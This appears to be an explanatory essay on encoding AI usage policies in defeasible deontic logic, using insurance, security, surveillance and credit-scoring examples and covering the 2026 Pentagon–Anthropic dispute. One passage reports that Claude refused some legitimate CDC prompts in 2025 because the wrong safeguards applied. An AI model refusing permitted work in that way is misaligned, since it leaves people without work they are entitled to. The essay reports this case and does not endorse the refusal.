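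The superiority relation lists which rules prevail over which. Lam and Hashmi illustrate it with a sales contract:

```
SPECIAL    special_order ⇒ ¬discount
PREMIUM    premium_customer ⇒ discount
PROMO      promotion ⇒ ¬discount

PROMO > PREMIUM,  PREMIUM > SPECIAL
```

Under the rule SPECIAL, a special order normally gets no discount. If a premium customer places the order, PREMIUM also applies and outranks SPECIAL, so the customer gets the discount. If the goods are also on promotion, PROMO outranks PREMIUM and the customer gets no discount. None of these rules refers to the others, so the supplier could add a fourth without rewriting them.

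When a rule states a norm, its arrow is marked with an operator. `A ⇒O B` makes B obligatory when A holds, and `A ⇒P B` makes B permitted. A ban on B is a rule that makes ¬B obligatory, as in standard deontic logic.

### The proof procedure

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares a proof in DDL to an argument. To prove a conclusion, you need an applicable rule for it, meaning one whose conditions all hold. You then have to rebut every rule for the opposite conclusion, either by showing that one of its conditions fails or by finding a stronger applicable rule for your conclusion.

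*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives the exact conditions. Slightly simplified, a program may conclude that q is obligatory if O q is a given fact, or if all of the following hold:

```
1.  None of  O ¬q,  ¬O q,  P ¬q  is a given fact.
2.  Some obligation rule for q is applicable.
3.  For every rule s for ¬q, either
      a condition of s fails, or
      some applicable rule t for q is stronger than s.
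      (If s is a permission rule or a defeater,
       t must be an obligation rule.)
```

Proving that q is permitted requires an applicable permission rule for q, and only obligation rules for ¬q count against it. Permission to speak and permission to stay silent can therefore hold at once.

The rule that wins in line 3 need not be the rule in line 2. Suppose a hospital and a device maker each forbid scans of an insulin pump, but each has given a tester permission. Each permission outranks only the ban issued by the same party. Neither permission defeats both bans alone, but together they do, so the tester may scan the pump, which seems right because both parties agreed.

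To conclude that a duty does not exist, a program must show that every way of proving the duty fails. An ordinary condition fails if it isn't among the facts. A condition with an operator in it, such as "p is forbidden", fails only when the program has shown that it can't be proved. A rule such as "if p is forbidden, then p is forbidden" therefore produces no verdict, because the program would already need to know whether p is forbidden to evaluate the rule.

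If the ranking has no cycles and the given facts don't already conflict, the procedure never makes an act both obligatory and forbidden, so the contradiction in the database example can't arise.

The procedure computes every obligation and permission in time proportional to the size of the rule set, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times atoms occur in them. It starts from the facts and deletes each settled condition from the rules that contain it, along with any rule that can no longer apply. The running time is linear because each occurrence can be deleted only once.

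That result applies to rules without variables. A rule about any user and any system stands for a separate rule for each pair, so with a thousand users and a thousand systems it becomes a million rules. This should seldom matter, because a check on one request involves only a few people and systems. The number of clauses is unlikely to be a problem either. Lam and Hashmi based their experiments on an Australian telecommunications code with 84 norms and definitions and 10 priorities, and Anthropic's universal standards list 88 prohibited uses.

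### An insurance claim with three outcomes

Anthropic treats determining the outcome of an insurance claim as a high-risk use. In DDL, the clauses that matter for a claim could look like this:

```
REVIEW     high_risk ⇒O review
WAIVER     high_risk, pays_claim, wholly_favourable,
           law_permits ⇒P ¬review
TELL       high_risk ⇒O disclose
FAVOUR     pays_claim ⇒ wholly_favourable
PARTIAL    pays_claim, reduced → ¬wholly_favourable

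WAIVER > REVIEW
```

REVIEW requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, but does not specify what makes a review meaningful. WAIVER lets the insurer act without that review. TELL is the duty to inform the claimant that AI was involved. The encoder added FAVOUR. Anthropic lists partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions as not wholly favourable, but does not define which outcomes are wholly favourable.

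Suppose a driver claims $800 for a broken windscreen, and the law allows automated payment.

If Claude recommends paying the full $800, the program first checks whether there is a duty to review. REVIEW applies and supports that duty. WAIVER is the only rule against it, so the program checks WAIVER's conditions. They are met because FAVOUR makes the payment wholly favourable and PARTIAL does not apply, since there was no reduction. No stronger rule defeats WAIVER, so the duty to review fails. The program then checks whether the review may be omitted. WAIVER supports this permission and outranks REVIEW, which opposes it, so the insurer may pay at once.

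If Claude recommends paying $500, the conditions of both FAVOUR and PARTIAL are met. PARTIAL is a strict rule, so it overrides FAVOUR without needing an entry in the ranking. The payment is therefore not wholly favourable, so WAIVER fails and no rule opposes REVIEW. A qualified person must look at the recommendation before the insurer pays.

If Claude recommends refusing the claim, there is no payment, so WAIVER fails and the duty to review holds again. The verdict is the same as for the $500 payment, but the program can explain it by reporting that the insurer paid nothing, rather than that the amount was reduced.

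A missing fact can make the verdict stricter or laxer, depending on which rule needs it. If the program has no record of whether the law allows automated payment, the exception WAIVER fails and the insurer must review. If it has no record that the payment was reduced, PARTIAL, an exception to WAIVER, fails and the insurer may skip the review. An insurer that would rather review too often should rewrite FAVOUR to require evidence of full, unconditional payment.

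The atom `reduced` is also open to interpretation. If the driver's insurance has a $200 deductible, a $600 payment is the full amount owed under the contract but less than the repair cost. Anthropic doesn't say whether this counts as a reduced amount. Deductibles are common, so the answer could decide a large share of real claims.

### Does the duty to disclose survive?

When the insurer pays in full, the program still derives a duty to tell the driver about the AI, because TELL applies and no rule supports the opposite. That result depends on how the encoder read the exclusions. Anthropic opens the list with "The requirements do not apply to", and favourable decisions are on it. Because "requirements" is plural, the exclusion would seem to lift disclosure as well as human review. But the paragraph on favourable decisions lifts only human review, and then adds, "Additional legal obligations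 such as disclosure may still apply." This could be a reminder that the policy's own disclosure rule continues, or it could refer only to duties under other laws.

The text supports two encodings. The narrower exclusion seems the better reading, since Anthropic would have had no reason to single out human review if none of the requirements applied. An encoder who disagrees can add a rule that permits non-disclosure and rank it above TELL. In both versions, the choice is a line in the program that a lawyer can find and object to.

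Some other exclusions do remove both duties, because under them there is no high-risk recommendation. One example is applying a fixed formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. The encoder would write this as a rule against `high_risk`, and neither REVIEW nor TELL would apply because both require that condition. Placing an exclusion in the definition rather than in a permission can therefore change which duties remain, even when the English looks similar.

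The encoder also had to state that WAIVER outranks REVIEW. Casini, Meyer and colleagues avoid this step in *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* by computing which norms are exceptions. In their example, PhD students may not be part-time, but those who work may be. Their algorithm detects that nobody can use the permission without breaking the general rule, so it places the permission on a more exceptional level.

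The automatic method would recognise WAIVER in the same way, but it would handle disclosure badly. In an exceptional case, it uses only the obligations that belong to the exceptional level. TELL is a general rule like REVIEW, so a claim paid in full would lose both duties, although the exception concerns only REVIEW. A stated priority suits this clause better because it affects only the two rules it names. The automatic method is also slower in the worst case, where its running time can grow exponentially.

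### Strong and weak permission

An insurer that pays in full has a strong permission to skip the review, because WAIVER grants it. It also has a weak permission to carry out the review, because no rule forbids it. Every strong permission is also a weak one, but the reverse doesn't hold. An obligation to do something implies only a weak permission to do it.

The encoder has to write the exception as a permission, not a duty. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* uses the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign allows them. If the exception is written as an obligation rule that outranks the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. In the insurance example, the same mistake would forbid the insurer from reviewing a full payment.

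A defeater would also work, since it blocks the opposite obligation just as a permission rule does, and the logic can treat it as a source of strong permissions. The main difference is that only permission rules can list several options in order of preference. Similarly, under US copyright law, an owner whose work someone has copied may claim actual damages or instead elect statutory damages, which the court sets within a range given in the statute.

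Strong permissions matter when another rule depends on them. Suppose the insurer adds a rule that whenever staff may omit a review, they must log the reason. In the basic version of the logic, only a strong permission meets that condition, so the log would cover the reviews that WAIVER excuses but not the emails and summaries that never needed a review. An encoder who wants weak permissions to count too can change one clause in the definition of an applicable rule.

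The two kinds also respond differently to new rules. Suppose Anthropic adds a duty to review every payment above $10,000, and the encoder forgets to rank it. An insurer with only a weak permission to skip the review would lose it immediately, because a duty now exists. But WAIVER is an express permission, and it blocks the new duty until somebody ranks the new rule above it. This protects people who rely on an exemption, but it is also a hazard for a safety policy, because an old exemption can disable a new restriction without anyone noticing. Whoever adds a restriction should test it against every existing permission.

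A general-purpose rule engine may not reproduce these results. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) shows that three standard ways of interpreting logic programs and arguments cannot capture weak permission when obligations conflict. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo) proposes a new interpretation that can.

### Authorised security work

Anthropic's section on computer security lists eight bans and ends with the exemption for lawful security work. The exemption adds little to six of the bans, which already contain a condition such as "without authorization". It does help someone who operates a system but does not own it, because the ban on looking for vulnerabilities applies unless the owner has authorised the search, while operating the system is enough to qualify for the exemption.

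The exemption matters most for the other two bans, on malicious code and on denial-of-service attacks, which have no such condition. Suppose a company's engineer asks Claude for a piece of ransomware to test whether the company's backups would survive an attack:

```
MALWARE    writes_malware ⇒O ¬proceed
OWN        security_work, own_system, lawful ⇒P proceed

OWN > MALWARE
```

MALWARE applies and would forbid the request. OWN also applies and outranks MALWARE, so the engineer has a strong permission. The same request from a stranger who shows no link to the system is forbidden, because OWN does not apply. But the exemption covers only its own section, so the encoder cannot rank OWN above the fraud section's separate ban on content for malware.

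The encoding near the start put the exemption inside the ban, as `not exempt`. Robaldo argues in *Deontic Logic Reified* that lawyers find superiority relations much more intuitive than this kind of negation, because they only have to say which norm is an exception to which. That is plausible, although the `not exempt` encoding can also take a new exemption as one extra line. Robaldo also points out that the rules can stay monotonic, meaning that more information never makes one of them stop applying. The verdicts still change with new information. For example, an insurer that learns a payment was reduced loses its permission to skip the review.

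Another way to write an exception causes more trouble. The telecommunications code that Horner and colleagues study forbids a supplier to close a customer's complaint, except with the customer's consent or after certain other steps. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote the permissions correctly but also added the absence of every exception to the ban, roughly as follows:

```
¬consent, ¬step_c, ¬step_d, ¬step_e ⇒O ¬close
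```

Horner and colleagues mark this as a fault because the extra conditions are unnecessary, but those conditions can also change the verdict. If the file doesn't show whether the customer consented, the program cannot establish `¬consent`, so the ban does not apply and the supplier may close the complaint. With the simpler rule, "if there is a complaint, do not close it", the ban holds until the supplier shows that an exception applies. In the security section, adding such conditions would let a stranger through because they gave no information about authorisation.

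### An exemption that may never apply

The security exemption works because its conditions are separate from the bans. For example, whether the engineer's company owns the network doesn't depend on whether the code is malicious. The exemption in Anthropic's surveillance section lacks this separation because it covers aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, legal research by courts and police, and journalism only "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above".

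Take a reporter who uses Claude to follow a minister's private jet through public flight data, without the minister's consent. The section forbids tracking people or their property without consent. A first attempt at an encoding is:

```
TRACK    tracks_without_consent ⇒O ¬proceed
PRESS    journalism, ¬prohibited_purpose ⇒P proceed

PRESS > TRACK
```

The effect of PRESS now depends on how `prohibited_purpose` is interpreted. The simplest interpretation is that a purpose is prohibited if it appears in the list of bans. Tracking someone without consent is on the list, so PRESS fails whenever TRACK applies. If the reporter isn't doing anything on the list, PRESS applies, but there is no ban for it to override. Every request therefore gets the same verdict with or without the exemption. At most, the exemption turns a weak permission into a strong one. Even that would not protect journalists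 from a ban added later, because the newly banned purpose would also count as prohibited.

Alternatively, "prohibited" could mean forbidden after the program has applied all the rules, including exemptions. The condition of PRESS then becomes ¬O ¬proceed, "it is not forbidden to proceed". This makes the exemption circular, because the program can't determine whether PRESS applies without first determining whether the reporter may proceed, which itself depends on whether PRESS applies. DDL therefore gives no verdict either way for a reporter who tracks somebody without consent, which is the case where the reporter most needs one.

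The exemption has an effect only if "purposes" means the aims behind an activity, such as helping the police to build a case or intimidating a critic. The reporter's aim is to inform the public, so PRESS applies and overrides the ban. The table compares the verdicts when an encoder omits the exemption, reads "purposes" as the listed conduct, or reads it as the aim.

| Activity | No exemption | Listed conduct | Aim |
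|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter tracks a minister's jet without consent | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| A newspaper counts flights by region, without names | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| A forum removes posts that break its own rules | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| An authorised security team monitors one employee's traffic for an intrusion, without consent | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

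Lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives each clause some effect, which favours the last column. But most of the bans describe conduct without naming an aim, so the encoder would have to list the prohibited aims. That would be drafting policy, which Anthropic should do. The sentence may also be there only to reassure readers that the section is not aimed at journalism as such, which is reasonable but can't be encoded as a rule.

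The exemption just before this one, for tracking that people have agreed to, does change verdicts. The ban on tracking already applies only without consent, so the exemption adds nothing there. But the section also bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and that ban does not mention consent. The exemption appears to permit an app that infers moods from a voice diary if the user opts in. A program can check for consent without first deciding whether the activity is prohibited.

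A developer could write a program to find exemptions that never change a verdict. The program would delete one exemption, run every combination of the relevant atoms, and compare the verdicts with those of the full rule set. Ten atoms give 1,024 combinations, which a procedure this fast can check easily. Any exemption the program finds is either redundant or badly worded, and the drafters could decide which before they publish.

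### LegalRuleML and Catala

LegalRuleML is a standard format for exchanging encoded legal rules, published by the standards body OASIS. It uses XML, a notation that marks each part of a document with a named tag. One tag records whether a rule is strict, defeasible or a defeater, and others mark obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Priorities are separate statements. The priority of the insurance waiver would be:

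```
<lrml:OverrideStatement>
  <lrml:Override over="#waiver" under="#review"/>
</lrml:OverrideStatement>
```

The format can also link each rule to the article it came from, which would help whoever updates the rules after a policy revision. It can't run by itself, so other software has to translate it into a logic. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif, in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal* (2025), describe a translator into DDL and try it on Australia's rules about old criminal convictions. In their test case, John was convicted of shoplifting at 17 and did not go to prison. For a date seven years later, the program derives that the five-year waiting period for minors is over, that the conviction is spent, and that John may keep it private. The privacy rule they print requires a pardon or a wrongful conviction, and John had neither,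 so the conclusion about privacy presumably relies on another rule for spent convictions.

The choice of translator can affect the verdict. Lam and Hashmi's translator turns a definition into a strict rule unless the encoder specifies otherwise. Under that default, FAVOUR in the insurance example would become strict and clash directly with PARTIAL, so a $500 payment would be both wholly favourable and not wholly favourable. To prevent this, the encoder has to explicitly mark FAVOUR as defeasible.

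Catala is a programming language for legislation, developed at the French research institute Inria. The programmer labels a general definition and marks another definition as an exception to that label, instead of keeping a separate list of priorities. For example, the programmer could define "review required" as true and add an exception that makes it false for lawful, wholly favourable payments. The exception prevails whenever its condition holds, and the code stays close to the order of the English text. If two exceptions to the same definition apply and give different answers, the program stops with an error.

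Catala suits rules that compute a value, such as the amount of a tax or a benefit. It has no operators for obligation or permission. A program could report that no review is required, but not whether an exception expressly waived the review or no rule required one. Catala also has no built-in way to represent a duty that arises from a breach, so the programmer would have to add one.

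## Clauses that conflict

In the insurance example, WAIVER is an exception to REVIEW because Anthropic's policy itself lifts human review for wholly favourable payments. An encoder can therefore rank WAIVER above REVIEW without adding anything to the policy. Two clauses conflict when both apply to a case, they lead to opposite conclusions, and the text does not rank them. The encoder then has to take a priority from somewhere else or accept that the rules give no answer.

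### Three legal tie-breakers

Lawyers have long used three principles to settle conflicts between laws. A rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, a more specific rule over a more general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. Courts read contracts similarly, particularly in giving specific terms more weight than general ones.

*Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2023) describes a case in which a judge resolved a conflict between two rules by ranking their sources. In 2019 the Italian government banned Sea Watch 3, a charity's ship carrying migrants rescued at sea, from Italian ports. After a two-week standoff, the captain, Carola Rackete, entered the port of Lampedusa, and the authorities arrested her. Rackete argued that the international law of the sea required her to enter. A judge agreed and ordered her release, because international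 law prevails over a government decree.

A program can use each principle to fill in the superiority relation before it processes any case. To prefer the higher source, the encoder labels every rule with its issuer and ranks the issuers once. To prefer the later rule, the program compares dates, and to prefer the more specific rule, it compares conditions. WAIVER has REVIEW's single condition plus three more, so it covers a narrower set of cases and takes priority. Comparing conditions can't rank two rules that merely overlap, such as one covering teenagers and one covering medication, which both apply when a teenager asks about a prescription.

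Within a single usage policy, specificity is usually the only principle that helps resolve conflicts, because the same company issues every clause and republishes the whole text with one effective date.

The principles can also disagree. Suppose a customer signed an agreement with OpenAI in March 2026 that expressly lets it train a competing model on OpenAI's outputs, while the November policy forbids this to everyone. The ban is later, but the permission is more specific. A program that applied both principles and kept both results would have this ranking:

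```
BAN     trains_rival ⇒O ¬proceed
DEAL    trains_rival, has_agreement ⇒P proceed

DEAL > BAN      more specific
BAN > DEAL      later
```

The ranking now contains a cycle. BAN and DEAL both apply and each outranks the other, so the proof procedure concludes that the training is both forbidden and permitted. To avoid this, the program should try the principles in a fixed order and stop at the first one that ranks the two clauses. Lawyers usually compare the clauses' sources first. When specificity and recency conflict, they tend to presume that a new general law does not change older special arrangements unless its wording shows otherwise.

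That presumption is unnecessary here because OpenAI's rules on training other models exempt whatever a customer's agreement expressly permits. DEAL > BAN is therefore a stated priority, and the apparent conflict is an exception.

### When nothing ranks the rules

Governatori and Rotolo also consider what would follow if no priority had been available in the Sea Watch case. They assume that completing the rescue requires entering the port. Slightly simplified, the two laws become:

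```
SEA       people_in_danger ⇒O rescue
DECREE    ship_banned ⇒O ¬rescue
```

To prove that the captain must complete the rescue, a program starts with the rule SEA, whose condition holds. But the condition of the opposing rule, DECREE, also holds, and no rule for the rescue outranks DECREE, so the proof fails. The proof of the opposite duty fails for the same reason, so the program derives neither duty. An act is weakly permitted when no duty forbids it, so the captain may enter the port or stay out.

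That result is tolerable for a captain who cannot obey both laws, but it is risky for a safety check. If an encoder leaves a ban and an express permission unranked, each blocks the other. The program can't derive that the act is forbidden or that it is strongly permitted, so the act is weakly permitted. A gate that stops only forbidden acts would let it through, just as it would a request for a cake recipe.

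A developer may want a person to review such cases, so the program must be able to distinguish a case where rules conflict from one the policy doesn't address. The logic that Governatori and Rotolo use has a weaker notion than proof, called support, which ignores unresolved conflicts. In the ship's case, both duties have support but neither has a proof. For the cake recipe, no ban has support. A program could send cases like the ship's to a reviewer and let cases like the recipe pass.

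### Blocking or propagating the doubt

An unresolved conflict can also affect verdicts on other matters. Logicians have two ways of handling this, called ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate them with a criminal trial in which two equally strong pieces of evidence point in opposite directions:

```
E1            evidence_1 ⇒ responsible
E2            evidence_2 ⇒ ¬responsible
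CONVICT       responsible ⇒ guilty
PRESUME       ⇒ ¬guilty
COMPENSATE    ¬guilty ⇒ compensation
NO_PAY        ⇒ ¬compensation

CONVICT > PRESUME,  COMPENSATE > NO_PAY
```

A rule with nothing before its arrow always applies. PRESUME is the presumption of innocence, and COMPENSATE is meant for people who were wrongfully accused. E1 and E2 cancel each other out, so the program can't establish whether the accused was responsible.

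Under ambiguity blocking, the program treats `responsible` as unproved. CONVICT therefore does not apply, no rule opposes PRESUME, and the program concludes that the accused is not guilty. That conclusion triggers COMPENSATE, so the accused also receives compensation.

Under ambiguity propagation, a rule with a disputed condition cannot prove anything, but it can still stop other rules. CONVICT has a disputed condition and outranks PRESUME, so the program derives neither guilt nor innocence. The condition of COMPENSATE is therefore unproven, and the program awards nothing. It doesn't rule compensation out either, because COMPENSATE now stops NO_PAY just as CONVICT stops PRESUME.

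Governatori and Rotolo want to combine blocking and propagation. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the accused should go free, but compensation seems unjustified because the evidence does not show that the accusation was wrong. Their logic therefore lets the encoder specify which standard an individual condition must meet. COMPENSATE can require that innocence be provable under propagation, while the verdict on guilt uses blocking. They also cite an argument that blocking corresponds to proof on the preponderance of the evidence, and propagation to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

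A developer would face the same choice if two logs disagreed about whether a system's owner had authorised a scan. Suppose the developer has suspended the customer's account and promises refunds for mistaken suspensions. With rules like those above, the customer gets both the account and a refund under blocking, while propagation leaves both undecided. Under the mixed version, the customer gets the account back without a refund, which is probably what most companies would choose.

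When the original conflict is between duties, the choice can determine whether a third party is criminally liable. Governatori and Rotolo add a rule to the ship example that makes it an offence for a public authority to force a rescue if refraining from it is permitted. Under blocking, refraining is permitted only because two laws cancelled each other, so an official who ordered the rescue would commit an offence. This conflicts with the principle that doubt in criminal law is resolved in favour of the accused. Governatori and Rotolo propose withholding a weak permission whenever a punishment depends on it. An encoder could get much the same protection by letting penalties depend only on strong permissions.

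### Credit scores and job applicants

Someone who does nothing obeys every ban at once, so bans alone never conflict. A ban can conflict only with a duty to act or an express permission. Usage policies consist mostly of bans and of duties that apply only to people who choose a certain use, so fewer conflicts are possible than a quick reading suggests.

Two clauses in Anthropic's usage policy may conflict over credit scoring. One forbids users to rate individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". The other, in the high-risk section, covers producing credit scores and requires human review and disclosure. A credit score is roughly an estimate of whether someone can be trusted to repay, so the ban might apply to a lender that the high-risk section seems to allow.

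In ordinary English, "without food or water" means with neither. On that reading, the ban applies only if the lender has neither told the applicant about the scoring nor obtained consent. The high-risk rules require the lender to tell applicants that AI produced the recommendation. If the lender does so in time, and if that notice counts as notification of the scoring, the ban does not apply.

A stricter reader could take the phrase to forbid scoring when either one is missing. A lender that notified applicants but never asked for consent would then break the ban while following all the high-risk rules. But even this is not a conflict in the logical sense, as an encoding of the strict reading shows:

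```
SCORE     rates_trust, ¬consented ⇒O ¬proceed
REVIEW    high_risk ⇒O review
TELL      high_risk ⇒O disclose
```

These rules don't conflict. A lender can satisfy all of them by getting consent, and one that scores applicants without consent has broken SCORE and still owes them a review. To create a conflict, the encoder would have to add a rule that permits credit scoring. The high-risk section provides some basis for one, since it repeats that criminal justice decisions remain prohibited but includes no similar statement about credit. But such a rule would rest on an inference, and the ordinary reading doesn't require it.

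The two clauses also differ in scope. The duty to disclose protects people who receive advice or are the subject of a decision. If a bank scores a million people for market research and never makes a lending decision about them, that duty does not arise. The ban may still apply, in which case the bank would have to notify them or get their consent.

In the OpenAI case, one ban prohibits judging or sorting people by their biometric data, social behavior or "personal traits". Another prohibits automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. Suppose a firm has a model rank job applicants by conscientiousness, and a manager checks the ranking before anyone acts on it. The manager's review satisfies the second ban but not the first, so the ranking is forbidden. Human review gives the firm only a weak permission, which any other ban can remove.

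The verdict is clear, but the rule behind it may be too broad. If "personal traits" is read widely enough to include skill and reliability, the first ban would cover nearly every assessment of an applicant. In employment, the clause on human review would then matter mainly for actions that don't evaluate anyone, such as changing shifts. OpenAI presumably did not intend this.

OpenAI's guidance on practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits describes social scoring more narrowly, requiring that the score lead to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated social context. A ranking based on a job interview would usually fall outside that description. However, the usage policy names social scoring as only one example of what it forbids, so the encoder can't use the narrower description for the whole clause. A superiority relation can't fix this because the difficulty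 is the meaning of "personal traits".

### Policy and local law

Real conflicts are more likely between a policy and a rule from another source. Anthropic tells users to follow local law where it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them. Suppose a court bars an insurer from contacting a claimant during a police investigation. TELL requires the insurer to inform the claimant about the AI, but the court order prevails. A law that adds to the requirements causes no conflict. For example, if a law also requires a written explanation, the insurer must inform the claimant about the AI and provide the explanation.

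Legal permissions need more care. Imagine a country that lets lenders reject applications automatically. In DDL, a permission to skip the review opposes the duty to carry it out. If the encoder ranks every legal rule above every policy rule, Anthropic's requirement disappears in that country. Yet a lender can easily respect both sources by reviewing the applications. One solution is to label each operator with its source:

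```
P_law ¬review        the law lets the lender skip the review
O_policy review      the policy requires the review
```

These statements are compatible because each describes what one source allows or requires. Only a legal duty not to review, O_law ¬review, would override the policy. Similarly, OpenAI's ban on real money gambling applies even in places where online casinos are legal.

OpenAI says its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", so following them is not enough to satisfy the law, but this does not establish which prevails if the two conflict. Under the principle of the higher source, the law prevails, since courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that requires someone to break the law.

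### Policy and negotiated contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI can both relax their public policies for particular customers. Anthropic can do this for a government customer only if it judges the agreed restrictions and safeguards adequate, and OpenAI's exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. A program must therefore take as input the customer's identity and the terms that customer has agreed to.

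Applying the wrong set of safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts how Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial model rather than a government version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to enable uses that suited the agency's mission.

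An exception need not lift every restriction. OpenAI can approve national security uses that its policy otherwise forbids, but it holds approved customers to its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. This takes a ranking with three levels:

```
NATSEC      national_security ⇒O ¬proceed
APPROVED    national_security, approved ⇒P proceed
CORE        mass_domestic_surveillance ⇒O ¬proceed

CORE > APPROVED,  APPROVED > NATSEC
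```

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the terms of one such contract became the subject of a public dispute and two lawsuits. The US Defense Department was using Claude under looser terms than Anthropic's public usage policy. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

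In the autumn of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing use of Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts include a provision of this kind. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In simplified form, where each line outranks the ones above it, the two positions were:

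```
Both              ⇒O ¬proceed
                  lawful ⇒P proceed

Anthropic adds    mass_surveillance ⇒O ¬proceed
                  lethal_autonomy ⇒O ¬proceed
```

Both versions forbid every unlawful use and permit every lawful use outside the exclusions, so they differ only on lawful uses that the exclusions cover. If the law already forbade everything in Anthropic's exclusions, they would never change a verdict. Anthropic thought they would, and its arguments did not depend on the uses being illegal. It said that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

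The tie-breakers could not settle which version applied. Hegseth's order bound the Department, Anthropic's policy bound customers who accepted it, and neither side could impose its wording on the other without an agreement. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have created a legal duty that overrode the contract, like the court order in the insurance example. Instead, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

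Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, though the Department remained free to choose another vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses.

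On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Both cases concern what the government may do to a vendor that refuses its terms. Neither ruling made the excluded uses permissible under Anthropic's contract, even where they are lawful. A program that contained Hegseth's order and Anthropic's policy could have detected that they conflict, but not determined which should prevail. A person has to set that priority and update it whenever the parties sign new terms or a court changes what they may do.

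## Terms that resist definition

A priority determines which of two rules prevails, but not what either rule means. People call most problems of meaning "ambiguity", but the word covers three problems that need different remedies. A sentence can have more than one grammatical structure. A word such as "meaningfully" can fit some cases clearly and others only arguably. A phrase such as "in order to harass" makes the verdict depend on someone's purpose.

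### "Without notification or their consent"

The ban on rating people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent", in Anthropic's policy, is grammatically ambiguous. Let N stand for "the user has notified the person", C for "the person has consented", and ∨ for "or". The two readings from the credit-score example forbid scoring when these formulas are true:

```
ordinary reading    ¬(N ∨ C)     notice and consent are both missing
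strict reading      ¬N ∨ ¬C      at least one of them is missing
```

The formulas differ only in how much the "not" covers, so logicians call this a scope ambiguity. The readings disagree in two of the four possible cases:

| Notified? | Consented? | Ordinary reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | allowed | forbidden |
| no | yes | allowed | forbidden |
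| no | no | forbidden | forbidden |

A person can consent without being notified. For example, a bank customer could agree to all future scoring when opening an account, and the bank could later produce a score without telling them. The section that contains the ban ends by exempting analysis that people "have agreed to". If a score counts as analysis, the exemption allows this case on either reading, and the readings differ only on people who were told but never agreed.

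The exemption also favours the ordinary reading. Combined with the strict reading, it produces a ban on all scoring without consent, whether or not the user notified anyone, so the word "notification" would never change a verdict.

The privacy section offers a weaker clue. It forbids certain profiles compiled "without those individuals' awareness and agreement", and if Anthropic deliberately chose "and" there and "or" here, the phrases should mean different things. But the choice of conjunction proves little, because "without hat and coat" usually means having neither.

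This ambiguity is the easiest of the three problems because the clause has only a few readings. A program can list every case where they differ, and the drafter can then reword the clause. For example, "unless you have notified them or they have consented" has only the ordinary meaning, and changing "or" to "and" gives it only the strict one.

### Vagueness and open texture

Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation. Reading the whole insurance file and sometimes overruling Claude clearly qualifies, while approving 400 recommendations an hour clearly does not, but no particular number of minutes separates the two. The word "needless" in the ban on cruelty toward models is similarly vague.

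A "qualified person" is defined as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. A program can check whether someone has a licence, which is a yes-or-no fact, but it is unclear how much experience is needed, for example when a nurse reviews decisions about back surgery.

Vague terms have borderline cases that people can already imagine. A term has open texture if a case nobody thought of could make it unclear whether the term applies, even if it has caused no trouble so far. Suppose a licensed doctor has a second AI model check Claude's recommendations and reads only that model's objections. It is hard to say whether this is a meaningful review by a qualified person, and specifying how many minutes the review must take or which diplomas the reviewer needs would not settle the question. The philosopher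 Friedrich Waismann wrote in 1945 that most empirical concepts have open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that this is why nobody can define such terms exhaustively.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In a 1957 Harvard lecture, he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that laws could not communicate anything unless their words had some settled meaning, as Pomona College's *Hart on judges* summarises. Every general word therefore has a core of clear cases, where officials can apply the rule as written, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where they have to decide on other grounds.

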